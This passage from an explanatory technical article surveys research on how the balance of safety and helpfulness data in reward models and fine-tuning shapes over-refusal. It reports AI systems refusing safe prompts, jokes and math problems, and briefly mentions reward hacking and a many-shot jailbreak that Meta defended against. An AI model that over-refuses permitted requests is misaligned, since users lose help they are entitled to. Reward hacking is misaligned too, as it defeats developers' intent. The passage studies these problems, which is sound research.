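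Larger models also learn more from each example. A 10% share contains only 4,200 harmlessness pairs, which may be enough for a model with 52 billion parameters but too few for one with 13 million. The sweep cannot separate this explanation from the others, because changing a subset's share always changed its number of pairs too.

### The loss-weight test

In its other experiment, Anthropic kept all the data and varied $\lambda$, the weight on the harmlessness loss. As $\lambda$ rose from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness pairs fell by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model. Bai and colleagues elsewhere report the same figures as increases in the error rate, so both are most likely percentage points.

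If the losses are sums over pairs, this raised the effective share of harmlessness data from about 31% to about 82%, with a drop of only 1.5 points.

Every helpfulness pair stayed in the training set, so a shortage of helpfulness data can't explain the small model's decline. This makes limited capacity a more likely cause, though a weight of 10 also makes training updates noisier.

The average of the two accuracies was higher at $\lambda = 2$ or $3$ than at $\lambda = 1$. With summed losses, those weights correspond to effective shares of 48% and 58%. An average that counts both test sets equally tends to be highest for a fairly even mixture, but a developer whose users rarely send harmful requests might reasonably prefer a different mixture.

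### Llama 2's two reward models

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, rather than looking for one data mixture that would serve both goals. They argued that two separate models would have an easier task, because a single model would have to judge responses and also distinguish adversarial prompts from safe ones.

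Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons of its own. In the safety task, annotators chose the better response and marked whether each response was safe. In 18% of the safety pairs, only the chosen response was safe; in 47%, both were safe; and in 35%, neither was. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator chose an unsafe response over a safe one.

Both reward models still trained on a mixture:

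| Reward model | Main data | Added data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | All of Meta's safety data and Anthropic's harmlessness subset, 90% of the mixture | Helpfulness data from Meta and from public datasets, 10% of the mixture |
| Helpfulness | All of Meta's helpfulness data | A sample of Meta's safety data and of public datasets, in "equal parts" |

The phrase "equal parts" could mean that there was as much added data as helpfulness data, or that half of the added data came from Meta's safety data and half from the public datasets.

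Touvron and colleagues chose these mixtures after extensive experiments. They found that making helpfulness data 10% of the safety mixture was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. This makes sense, since a model trained only to detect unsafe responses has little basis for choosing between two safe ones. The final safety model still got only 56.9% of these pairs right, compared with 94.3% of the pairs in which only the chosen response was safe.

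The accuracies of the two final models on each other's test sets, and on Anthropic's data, were as follows.

| Test set | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

The helpfulness model was almost as good as the safety model at judging safety, but the safety model was clearly worse than the helpfulness model at judging helpfulness. The difference was larger for pairs in which annotators had called one response "significantly better". On those helpfulness pairs, the safety model scored 64.6% and the helpfulness model 80.7%. On those safety pairs, the safety model scored 94.3% and the helpfulness model 89.9%.

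Neither of Meta's models scored below chance on the other's test set. This fits Anthropic's finding that a small share of the missing subset prevents the worst failures, but the comparison is loose. Because nearly half of Meta's safety pairs had two safe responses, the safety model probably learned something about helpfulness too. Meta also tested SteamSHP-XL, a public model built to predict which response people find more helpful. It scored 66.8% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and only 34.2% on its harmlessness pairs.

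Separate reward models still have to produce a single reward for RLHF. Instead of adding the scores with fixed weights, Meta switched between them. With $R_s$ for the safety score, converted to a number between 0 and 1, and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, the rule was

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if prompt } x \text{ has a safety tag, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

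Meta then rescaled the resulting score before training on it. On the safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored below it. The tags on risky prompts were therefore important. They sorted prompts explicitly, something Bai and colleagues suspected their mixed reward models did internally.

Other developers have continued to use two reward models. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs and a safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek assigned every general query to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) also describes separate helpfulness and safety models, built on Meta's Llama 3.

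### Repeats on newer models

Anthropic's and Meta's experiments are now old, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the full sweep on a current model. The closest thing to a repeat is *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026), which reports that Anthropic's dataset was still being downloaded more than 28,000 times a month as of October 2026.

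They trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's data, using three sizes each of the open model families GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They tested only three mixtures: helpfulness pairs alone, harmlessness pairs alone, and both together. The table gives the average accuracy on four sets of test pairs, where each pair contains a refusal and an answer. Two of the sets come from XSTest, Röttger and colleagues' suite of safe questions that sound alarming, which also includes harmful questions for contrast.

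| Prompts | Better response | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| XSTest, harmful | Refusal | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, safe | Answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

Anthropic's below-chance result holds here too, including on test pairs from outside the training data. Models trained only on harmlessness data preferred the refusal in about 94% of the XSTest pairs with safe requests. Mixing in helpfulness data helped with most of the failures, but the models still scored below chance on dangerous requests, where the refusal was the better response.

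The evidence on model size is less consistent. In the SmolLM2 family, models trained on both subsets were less accurate on held-out Anthropic data than the single-subset models, by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 at 360 million, and 1 at 1.7 billion. This shrinking gap matches Anthropic's pattern. In the GPT-2 family, the gap did not shrink steadily with size and was widest in the largest model, whose results also varied the most between runs. All of these models are small, and the largest has about a thirtieth as many parameters as Anthropic's largest.

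Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict in the models' neurons. They selected the 10% that were most active on each subset and found that the helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets. When they switched off the shared neurons in the mixed models, accuracy fell by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one set made little difference.

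They then copied the shared neurons' activations from the single-subset models into the mixed ones. On harmlessness tests, activations from the helpfulness model and from the harmlessness model usually pushed accuracy in opposite directions. Helpfulness tests showed hardly any such pattern. The harmlessness results, at least, support the idea that the two goals compete for the same parts of a small model. Mixing also pulled the reward scores closer to zero. Bai and colleagues had seen a milder version of this, with mixed models that were slightly underconfident about which response people would prefer.

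In *Think Twice* (2025), removing the only dataset with safety data lowered a reward model's score on RMB, a reward model benchmark, by 5.0 points. In *URPO* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to judge responses from a mixture of preference and reasoning data. Doubling the preference data relative to the reasoning data raised its average score on RewardBench, another reward model benchmark, only from 85.15 to 85.31. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learned a separate loss weight for every preference pair to filter out bad data and adapt to specialized subjects. They did not study the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

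A very small number of labels can have a large effect. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 responses from real conversations, using each user's next message to judge how good the response was. Users often complained when a model rightly refused a harmful request, so the researchers corrected the labels for about 572 of these refusals, or 0.3% of the data. When they trained their 4-billion-parameter model without the correction, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on pairs where the refusal was better, but rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on safe prompts, where the answer was better.

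The 572 labels were a tiny share of the whole dataset but probably a large share of the examples that showed how to score a justified refusal. However, some of the drop may be due to instability, because leaving out a different cleaning step, unrelated to refusals, also lowered accuracy on the refusal pairs, to 68.3%.

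## How the amount of safety data changes refusals

The early Anthropic assistants that recommended therapy to any user who expressed displeasure had been trained with RLHF on both helpfulness and red-team prompts. Bai and colleagues worked out what had gone wrong by tracking helpfulness and harmlessness separately. While training a 52-billion-parameter model, they regularly tested it on new helpfulness and red-team prompts and had the reward model score its responses. They then compared these scores with the reward model's scores for the responses in the human comparison data.

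On red-team prompts, the reward model rated the trained model's responses, on average, as safer than most of the responses crowdworkers had compared in the harmlessness data. On ordinary prompts, its average score stayed within the normal range of the helpfulness data. Training had optimized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. Bai and colleagues expected such an assistant to be very hard to provoke but not very helpful.

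Harmlessness was the easier goal because a curt refusal is enough on red-team prompts. A model that can't yet distinguish harmful requests from merely sensitive ones can probably also raise its score by being cautious with both. This caution won't lower its score much if few of the ordinary prompts in training are sensitive.

More harmlessness data of the same kind would not have helped much, because if a flat refusal counts as the least harmful response, further comparisons can't teach the model a better one. Later sample responses still showed traces of the refusal habit, even after Anthropic raised the fraction of helpfulness prompts in RLHF. This account shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

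### Llama 2's test

To measure the effect for Llama 2, Meta trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples, adding a different fraction of its roughly 100,000 safety samples for each. Meta labeled each model by the percentage of the safety data it received, which is much larger than the share of safety data in the whole mixture.

| Safety data used | Safety samples (approximate) | Share of the mixture |
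|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 25% | 25,000 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 5.3% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 10% |

As the safety data increased, the average safety score on risky prompts rose considerably, and the lowest-scoring responses gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Meta suggested this was probably because there was already enough helpfulness data. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models.

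Meta also trained a classifier to detect over-refusals. As the amount of safety data increased, the over-refusal rate on ordinary prompts from the helpfulness test sets rose only from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight among roughly 16,000 prompts. On 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, the rate rose from 15% to 27%, or from about 32 refusals to about 57.

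With only 210 prompts, each of these rates has a margin of error of about five or six points. The difference between the lowest and highest rates is probably real, but smaller differences between the six models could be due to chance. If the 15% is the rate for the model with no added safety data, that model already had more than half of the final over-refusal. Some of this may have come from refusals in the helpfulness data or from classifier errors.

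The over-refusal rate was more than 500 times as high on borderline prompts as on ordinary ones, as expected if the safety share matters mainly for prompts that resemble those in the safety data. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would hardly notice the problem. But if 1% of users' requests were borderline and the model refused 27% of them, it would over-refuse about five times as many borderline requests as ordinary ones.

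On some prompts, the models seem to have started refusing once the safety data passed a certain amount. When Meta asked for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast, the models trained with up to 10% of the safety data wrote some. The model with 25% refused and then offered milder jokes, and the models with 50% and 100% only refused. Another prompt asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. Five of the six models played along, but the one with all the safety data declined and objected to the word "abomination", which the prompt had used to describe pineapple on pizza. Its response got a helpfulness score of 0.04, compared with 0.81 for the model with half the safety data. Meta picked these examples as illustrations, and such failures were evidently too rare to lower the average helpfulness score.

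The test can't separate the effect of the number of safety samples from the effect of their share of the data, because both rose together. For example, it doesn't show whether 100,000 safety samples would have had the same effect alongside ten times as much helpfulness data.

It is also unclear what kind of training the test used. Meta described it as varying the safety data in the RLHF stage, but it fine-tuned the pretrained model for two passes over the data, using the SFT procedure. Meta had collected only a few thousand safety demonstrations for SFT before it switched to RLHF, far fewer than the test's 100,000 safety samples. The samples may therefore have come from preference data, with the model learning to imitate the chosen responses. In that case, the rejected responses would not have been used.

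### Model size and language

For Llama 3, Meta compared many mixtures of safety and helpfulness data on models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It measured how often each model broke Meta's safety policy on harmful prompts and how often it refused borderline ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the smaller model needed a higher proportion of safety data in SFT to become comparably safe. The larger model achieved a better tradeoff between the two rates, which Meta attributed to that model's greater ability to tell harmful prompts from borderline ones.

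This agrees with Anthropic's finding that larger reward models depended less on the mixture. It also means that a small model needs more safety data and is worse at limiting the resulting caution to harmful requests. Meta varied the safety mixture by model size in DPO too. Its tests contained more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability, but they are internal, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

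The overall share of safety data can also hide differences between languages. Meta found that safety training in English did not carry over readily to other languages, and that some languages needed much more safety data than others. It gradually added harmful and borderline prompts in each language while tracking how often the model gave unsafe responses and how often it refused harmless prompts.

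More safety data did not always increase over-refusal. Some attackers fill a very long prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, to get the model to continue the pattern. Meta added SFT examples in which the assistant responds safely to such prompts. The attacks became much less effective, and over-refusal barely changed. Few ordinary requests resemble these attacks, so the model probably seldom confused the two.

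### When more safety data stops paying off

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that, in earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, models often responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts when about 5% of their SFT examples were refusals. Adding more safety data can improve only the remaining unsafe responses, while its side effects may continue to grow.

In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found such a pattern with DPO. They mixed different amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples and trained two instruction-tuned models on these mixtures. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the models' responses to 10,000 difficult prompts from a search app to be safe, and the models' average score on 12 capability benchmarks.

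| Safety data | Share of the mixture | Llama 3 8B: safe responses | Llama 3 8B: benchmarks | Qwen2 7B: safe responses | Qwen2 7B: benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 53.8% | 67.3% | 54.5% | 79.5% |
| 20,000, ordinary DPO | 7% | 70.9% | 67.3% | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| 60,000, ordinary DPO | 19% | 77.6% | 59.8% | 76.6% | 71.0% |
| 14,000 selected, modified DPO | 5% | 90.2% | 67.9% | 90.8% | 80.4% |

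The first 20,000 safety examples raised the models' safety scores by about 15 to 17 points and barely lowered their benchmark scores. The next 40,000 raised safety by less than 7 points and lowered benchmark scores by about 8. Llama 2's steady helpfulness scores are consistent with this, because Meta only tested mixes with up to 10% safety data.

Tan and colleagues describe models trained on too much safety data as "over safe", meaning that they refuse more without understanding what makes a response safe. The benchmark scores are weak evidence for this. Few grade-school math problems or reading questions sound dangerous, so a drop across nearly all the benchmarks may come more from lost skills than from refusals. Testing the models on borderline prompts would measure refusals more directly.

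The effect of more safety data also depended on its type. Tan and colleagues divided harmful prompts into three types: explicit prompts, which contain forbidden content such as slurs but no bad intent; implicit prompts, which have bad intent but no such content; and prompts with both. With implicit prompts, safety improved quickly and then leveled off, changing little beyond 3,000 examples. With explicit prompts, safety kept improving as the data grew but never reached a satisfactory level.

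Their explanation is that safety training can teach a model how to respond to bad intent, but adds little to its knowledge of what is dangerous. For example, acetaminophen is a common painkiller, while acetomorphine is another name for heroin. A model that doesn't know this can't tell which is dangerous, and more training on refusals may lead it to refuse questions about both. When the researchers let a model look up information and check its own response, its safety score on explicit prompts rose from 72.9% to 90.1%, and its average helpfulness stayed around 80%. This supports the idea that missing knowledge was part of the problem.

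The selected set of 14,000 examples had 10,000 explicit, 3,000 implicit and 1,000 mixed prompts. Based on their experiments, Tan and colleagues recommend ranges for each type that add up to about 5 to 8 safety examples per 100 general ones. But the run with the selected data also used a modified form of DPO, which learns only from the parts of a response identified, using reward scores or by annotators, as making it good or bad. The table therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of data.

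Adding safety data can make a model less safe. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while training three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on math problems. Safer models generally refused more of the safe prompts in XSTest. Raising the safety share sometimes made harmful prompts succeed more often. *DataRx* suggests that noisy examples gave the models poor guidance, or that a narrow set of examples made them overfit to a few kinds of risk. Meta concluded from its Llama 3 experiments that the quality of safety data mattered more than the quantity.

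### Bare refusals and explanations

The wording of the safe responses also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) used SFT to train four models on 1,024 general examples and between 256 and 2,048 safety examples, so safety data made up 20% to 67% of the total. They wrote several versions of each safe response. One was a bare refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Another gave only the reasons for declining, such as that counterfeiting money is illegal and can bring severe penalties.

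The next table shows over-refusal rates on 550 safe prompts that sound harmful, calculated from the published compliance rates. Kim and Kim counted a response as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer or ethical warning, even if it also answered the question. Their rates therefore can't be compared with Llama 2's.

| Model | Safe responses in training | 256 safety examples | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
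|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bare refusals | 54% | 68% | 75% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasons only | 35% | 29% | 33% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | Bare refusals | 45% | 53% | 54% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | Reasons only | 24% | 29% | 31% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bare refusals | 46% | 61% | 58% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reasons only | 32% | 33% | 41% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Bare refusals | 58% | 63% | 75% | 81% |
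| Qwen2.5 7B | Reasons only | 29% | 30% | 42% | 44% |

When the responses in the safety data were bare refusals, increasing the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048 raised over-refusal by 12 to 28 points. When the responses gave only reasons, over-refusal stayed about level for Llama but rose by 9 to 15 points for the other three models. Leaving out the refusal still kept over-refusal lower for every model and every amount of data. Responses with both a refusal and reasons already produced high over-refusal rates at 256 examples, and these rose by another 4 to 10 points.

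The extra bare refusals made the models only slightly safer. With 256 examples, the models complied with at most 5% of the requests in either of two sets of harmful prompts, and with 2,048 examples, at most 1%. The models trained on reasons alone were slightly less safe. They complied with up to 6% of the requests in a set at the smallest data size, up to 12% at sizes in between, and up to 4% at the largest.

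Kim and Kim suspected that polite refusals reduce compliance on safe prompts so much because models learn to connect a fixed opening with alarming words in the prompt, whatever the prompt means. To test this, they added refusals only to the roughly 51 training responses whose prompts contained a particular word, and left the other responses as reasons only. When the word was "shoot", Llama's compliance on safe prompts containing it fell from 88% to 72%. With "money", it fell from 60% to 42%. With the other three words they tested, it changed by no more than two percentage points.

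Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 35% to 55% when every safety response began with the harmless phrase "Thank you for asking!" followed by the reasons. For responses that contained both a refusal and reasons, using 15 different refusals instead of a single standard one lowered the over-refusal rate from 60% to 45%. Repetition itself therefore seems to be part of the problem. Length was not the main cause, because explanations cut to one sentence, about as long as a bare refusal, still caused far less over-refusal than bare refusals did.

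Larger models did not consistently over-refuse less in this experiment. With 256 bare refusals, the over-refusal rate was 60% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 54% for the 8-billion-parameter one. For Qwen, it was 43% with 72 billion parameters and 58% with 7 billion. The benefit Meta saw from larger models may depend partly on its training data, which also included borderline prompts with helpful answers.

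All these results come from SFT, and the wording might have a different effect in DPO, where the rejected responses also affect training. Safety data can also have less effect in DPO than its quantity suggests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop small Portuguese-language models from complying with harmful requests. All three failed, but SFT on safety data then worked. In one of the failed attempts, the training metric reached a perfect score while the model's responses didn't change.

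Kim and Kim held the amount of general data fixed, so the number of safety examples and their share rose together, as in Meta's test. Menezes and colleagues varied only the mixture's composition, with general data making up from 10% to 60% of their safety training. Over-refusal did not consistently rise or fall with that share, and the trend changed at 40% to 50% general data. This suggests that the share itself matters, at least for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. But they measured over-refusal on only 184 prompts, so some of the irregularity may be noise.

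The content of the general data can matter as much as its share. Kim and Kim took their general data from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that safety training alongside Alpaca consistently caused strong over-refusal. Using safe examples matched to the features that trigger refusals gave a much better balance.

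## The balance between refusing and complying examples

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an OpenAI experiment in which safety data made up only about 1% of a reward model's training data. The language model trained with that reward model still refused every safe prompt in their evaluation. They traced these refusals to an imbalance in the safety data, which contained about three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. By comparison, Llama 2 refused 27% of borderline prompts when safety data made up about 10% of its mixture.

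The team started from helpfulness data with no requests for unsafe content and added a safety subset of 5,871 training prompts. For 2,679 of these, the right response was a hard refusal, meaning a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Another 2,679 were safe prompts that the model should comply with, including borderline ones such as a request to classify a hateful text. The remaining 513 called for a soft refusal, such as an empathetic reply to a user who asks about methods of self-harm.

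Annotators collected four responses to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7, and the team turned the ratings into preference pairs. On a hard-refusal prompt, a good refusal got a 7. On a safe prompt, a refusal should get a low rating, but the data include that rating only if one of the four responses is a refusal. The instructions called for diverse responses but didn't specify how often to include a refusal, and only a third of the safe prompts had one. The reward model's training data therefore contained good refusals for about 2,700 prompts and bad refusals for about 900.

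Keeping the safety data to a small share gave little protection, because the helpfulness data contained hardly any comparisons on borderline prompts. By the formula for $w(x)$, if a borderline prompt is 1,000 times as common in the safety subset as in the rest of the data, about 91% of the comparisons on it come from the safety subset, even at a 1% share.

If refusals won three comparisons for every one they lost, a reward model that ignored the prompt and learned only this ratio would prefer a refusal 75% of the time and score it $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ points above the alternative. But on safe prompts, OpenAI's reward model gave refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers, so it had learned part of the difference between safe and unsafe prompts.

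Nearly equal scores don't fully explain why the model refused everything, because in the formula for the best possible model $\pi^*$, two responses with equal scores keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. Refusing probably earned high rewards on hard-refusal prompts and then spread to safe prompts, where almost nothing discouraged it. A standard refusal is also easy to get right every time, while a helpful answer can contain mistakes. Mu and colleagues say that the close scores made it easier for the model to "reward hack", or get a high score without doing what the developers want.

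To repair the data, the team replaced one imperfect response to each of the 2,679 safe prompts with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50. This gave every safe prompt an example of a bad refusal without changing the subset's share of the data. A second model trained on the repaired data no longer refused everything.

### Rewards from written rules

Mu and colleagues compared this second model with one trained by a method they call rule-based rewards. Instead of collecting pairs that show which refusals are good, they wrote the rules down and had a language model check them during reinforcement learning. This grader estimates the probability that a simple statement about a response is true, such as that it contains an apology, criticizes the user, or includes disallowed content. The rules specify which combinations are best for each type of prompt. The total reward is

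$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i a_i\,u_i(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{help}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, $u_i$ are the grader's probabilities and some combinations of them, and $a_i$ are weights.

To set the weights, the team generated four responses of known quality for each prompt. On a hard-refusal prompt, for example, these could be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones, and one response with the disallowed content. For every pair in which one response should rank above another, the fitting procedure minimized

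$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

which is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. There are only about 20 weights for each type of prompt, so this takes a few minutes on a laptop. The researchers labeled only 518 responses by hand, to tune the grader's instructions.

When the model refuses a safe prompt during training, the rules lower its reward directly, so it no longer matters how often annotators included bad refusals. The method works best where people can state clearly what they want, and Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to qualities such as how good an essay is.

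The table compares OpenAI's largest test models. Over-refusal is the share of safe prompts that a model refused, and unsafe content is the share of responses with disallowed material. Researchers who knew the policy well rated one set of responses without knowing which model had written them, and the grader rated a separate set.

| Training | Over-refusal (people) | Unsafe content (people) | Over-refusal (grader) | Unsafe content (grader) |
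|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 1.9% | 6.4% | 2.2% | 13.0% |
| With repaired human safety data | 15.3% | 0% | 15.6% | 1.0% |
| With rule-based rewards | 3.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% | 6.1% |

The repaired human data produced the safest model. Including equal numbers of good and bad refusals had fixed the most severe over-refusal, but the model still refused about 15% of safe prompts. One possible reason is that the added refusals came from a short list, so the reward model may have learned to penalize those phrases more than refusals in general.

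Which model is best depends on how much a developer minds each kind of error. Mu and colleagues combine the two rates into an F1 score, on which the rule-based model gets 97.1 in the human evaluation, the helpfulness-only model 95.8, and the human-data model 91.7. The helpfulness-only model had no safety training, yet it scores higher than the human-data model, which produced no unsafe content there. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the helpfulness-only model produced disallowed content 31% of the time, compared with 4% for the rule-based model and 0.2% for the human-data model.

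The human-data model refused 4.5% of 198 safe prompts from XSTest, compared with 0.5% for each of the other two models. The prompts in the human evaluation came from XSTest and from WildChat conversations that a moderation model had flagged. If the human-data model refused XSTest prompts at the same rate in the human evaluation, it must have refused around 40% of the flagged WildChat prompts that people considered safe. Testing it only on XSTest would then have missed most of its tendency to refuse safe prompts.

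The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the models were also trained on different SFT examples, and the human and automatic labels sometimes disagreed about which prompts were safe. Better evidence comes from a medium-sized model, whose over-refusal fell by 16 percentage points when the team added the rule-based reward to the reward model trained on human safety data.

The size of the subset still mattered. When Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 responses, spread evenly over the types of behavior and content, the model did slightly worse on both safety and over-refusal than with the full human data. They suspect that a reward model can't learn the boundary between refusing and complying from so few examples.

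### Changing the mix of prompts

Rule-based rewards allowed the team to vary the prompts in reinforcement learning while keeping the scoring rules the same, which it did in three experiments with medium-sized models.

| What changed | Effect on safety | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| More safety prompts overall | Rose | Over-refusal rose slightly, and the style of refusals improved the most |
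| More hard-refusal prompts relative to safe ones | Rose | Over-refusal rose clearly |
| Soft-refusal prompts raised from about a quarter of the number of safe prompts to about the same number | No harm | The style of soft refusals improved, with no harm to other safety behavior |

The first experiment suggests that adding safety prompts of every kind is less risky than adding only prompts that call for a refusal. The second is the most direct test of balance in OpenAI's work and shows a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

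The third experiment shows that a small group of examples can need a larger share of the training data for the model to learn the behavior they demonstrate. Soft refusals require a specific style, and the model handled them poorly until it was trained on more of them.

The grader can also introduce an imbalance. With the smallest grader, the total reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one in 33% of the relevant comparisons on safe prompts, but in only 5% on hard-refusal prompts. With the largest grader, these error rates were 1.5% and 0.3%. Models trained with smaller graders also over-refused more. The smaller graders rewarded good refusals reliably but penalized bad ones unreliably, which effectively recreated the original problem.

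### Safe prompts that resemble harmful ones

OpenAI's safe prompts included borderline cases chosen to show where refusal should stop. Ordinary safe prompts may show this much less well. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* compared the two kinds in March 2026. The researchers used a language model to remove the harmful part of each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a question about how to get documents from one legally. They call the remaining text a refusal trigger, because a model that learns to refuse the original prompt may also learn to refuse the harmless wording in it.

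An uncensored version of Llama 3 8B refused 3.6% of the triggers before safety training and 100% after SFT on harmful prompts alone. When safe examples received 80% of the loss weight, the model still refused 71%. It refused fewer triggers when the researchers reworded them to be less like the original harmful prompts, but it still refused 45% of the least similar versions.

Next, they trained the model on harmful prompts together with either 248 safe prompts made from the triggers or about 22,000 general safe prompts from Alpaca. The table gives the results for SFT.

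| Test | Before safety training | With about 22,000 general prompts | With 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Grade-school math problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database questions refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Difficult borderline prompts refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests not refused | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched prompts greatly reduced over-refusal, although the model still refused more than half of the difficult borderline prompts and failed to refuse a few more harmful requests. SFT with the general prompts may be an unusually weak baseline, because it produced a model that refused 96% of math problems. When the researchers used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward instead, the model refused no math problems with either set. The difference on difficult borderline prompts remained, with the model refusing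 98% of them after training with the general set and 57% with the matched set.

This comparison changed both the kind of safe prompt and the number of prompts, so it does not measure the effect of a ratio. To help separate the two, another test replaced the matched prompts with looser rewordings, which should have left their number about the same. Refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to 55% with moderately loose versions and to 60% with the loosest, while the share of harmful requests the model complied with fell from 8% to about 4%. How closely the safe prompts resemble the harmful ones therefore seems to matter even when their number doesn't change.

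### How the safe answers are written

The responses to borderline prompts can also affect over-refusal and safety. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced about 16,000 prompts that sound dangerous but are safe, covering 44 topics. One language model wrote the prompts and another criticized them, and the team kept only those that at least one of several test models refused. The responses in the training set distinguish safe and unsafe readings of the request, answer the safe one in detail, and explain the concern about the other.

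Zhang and colleagues used SFT to train pretrained models on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 of these borderline ones, a ratio of about 90 to 10 that they took from earlier work. They compared these models with ones trained on general data alone and did not try other ratios. The general data came either from Tulu 3, a broad set of instructions, or from OpenThoughts, a set of worked reasoning problems. OR-Bench is a separate collection of borderline prompts, and AdvBench is a collection of harmful prompts.

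| Model and general data | Useful responses on OR-Bench, without and with borderline data | Safe responses on AdvBench, without and with borderline data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Tulu 3 | 45% → 65% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Tulu 3 | 53% → 77% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenThoughts | 98% → 100% | 17% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, OpenThoughts | 98% → 100% | 32% → 100% |

Models trained only on Tulu 3 refused too much, and adding borderline data made them more willing to answer. Models trained only on OpenThoughts answered almost everything, and adding borderline data made them safer, even though its prompts were all safe. The best amount of borderline data probably depends on how the rest of the mixture already makes the model behave.

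These results might look worse under a stricter test, because the scoring counts a response that helps partly while avoiding anything harmful as useful on a borderline prompt and as safe on a harmful one. A model that answered every prompt this way would get 100% on both tests. The careful answer in the earlier three-response example ranked first for a similar reason.

### Equal numbers with unequal effects

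Balancing the number of refusing and complying examples may not balance their effects on the model, even when the examples are correctly labeled. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a fixed mixture of 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with helpful answers, and 100 borderline prompts with helpful answers. They found that the updates from harmful examples point in similar directions and add up, while updates from the other examples vary more and partly cancel out.

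A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. If $n$ updates all have length 1 and every two of them have cosine similarity $c$, their sum has length

$$\sqrt{n + n(n-1)c}$$

For 100 updates, this is about 71 when $c = 0.5$ and about 24 when $c = 0.05$, so one group can move the model about three times as far as another group of the same size.

Whether this movement increases over-refusal depends on its direction. For a borderline prompt, let $m$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. One small training step on the harmful examples changes $m$ by approximately

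$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\big(g_{\text{refuse}}\cdot \bar g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{help}}\cdot \bar g_{\text{harm}}\big)$$

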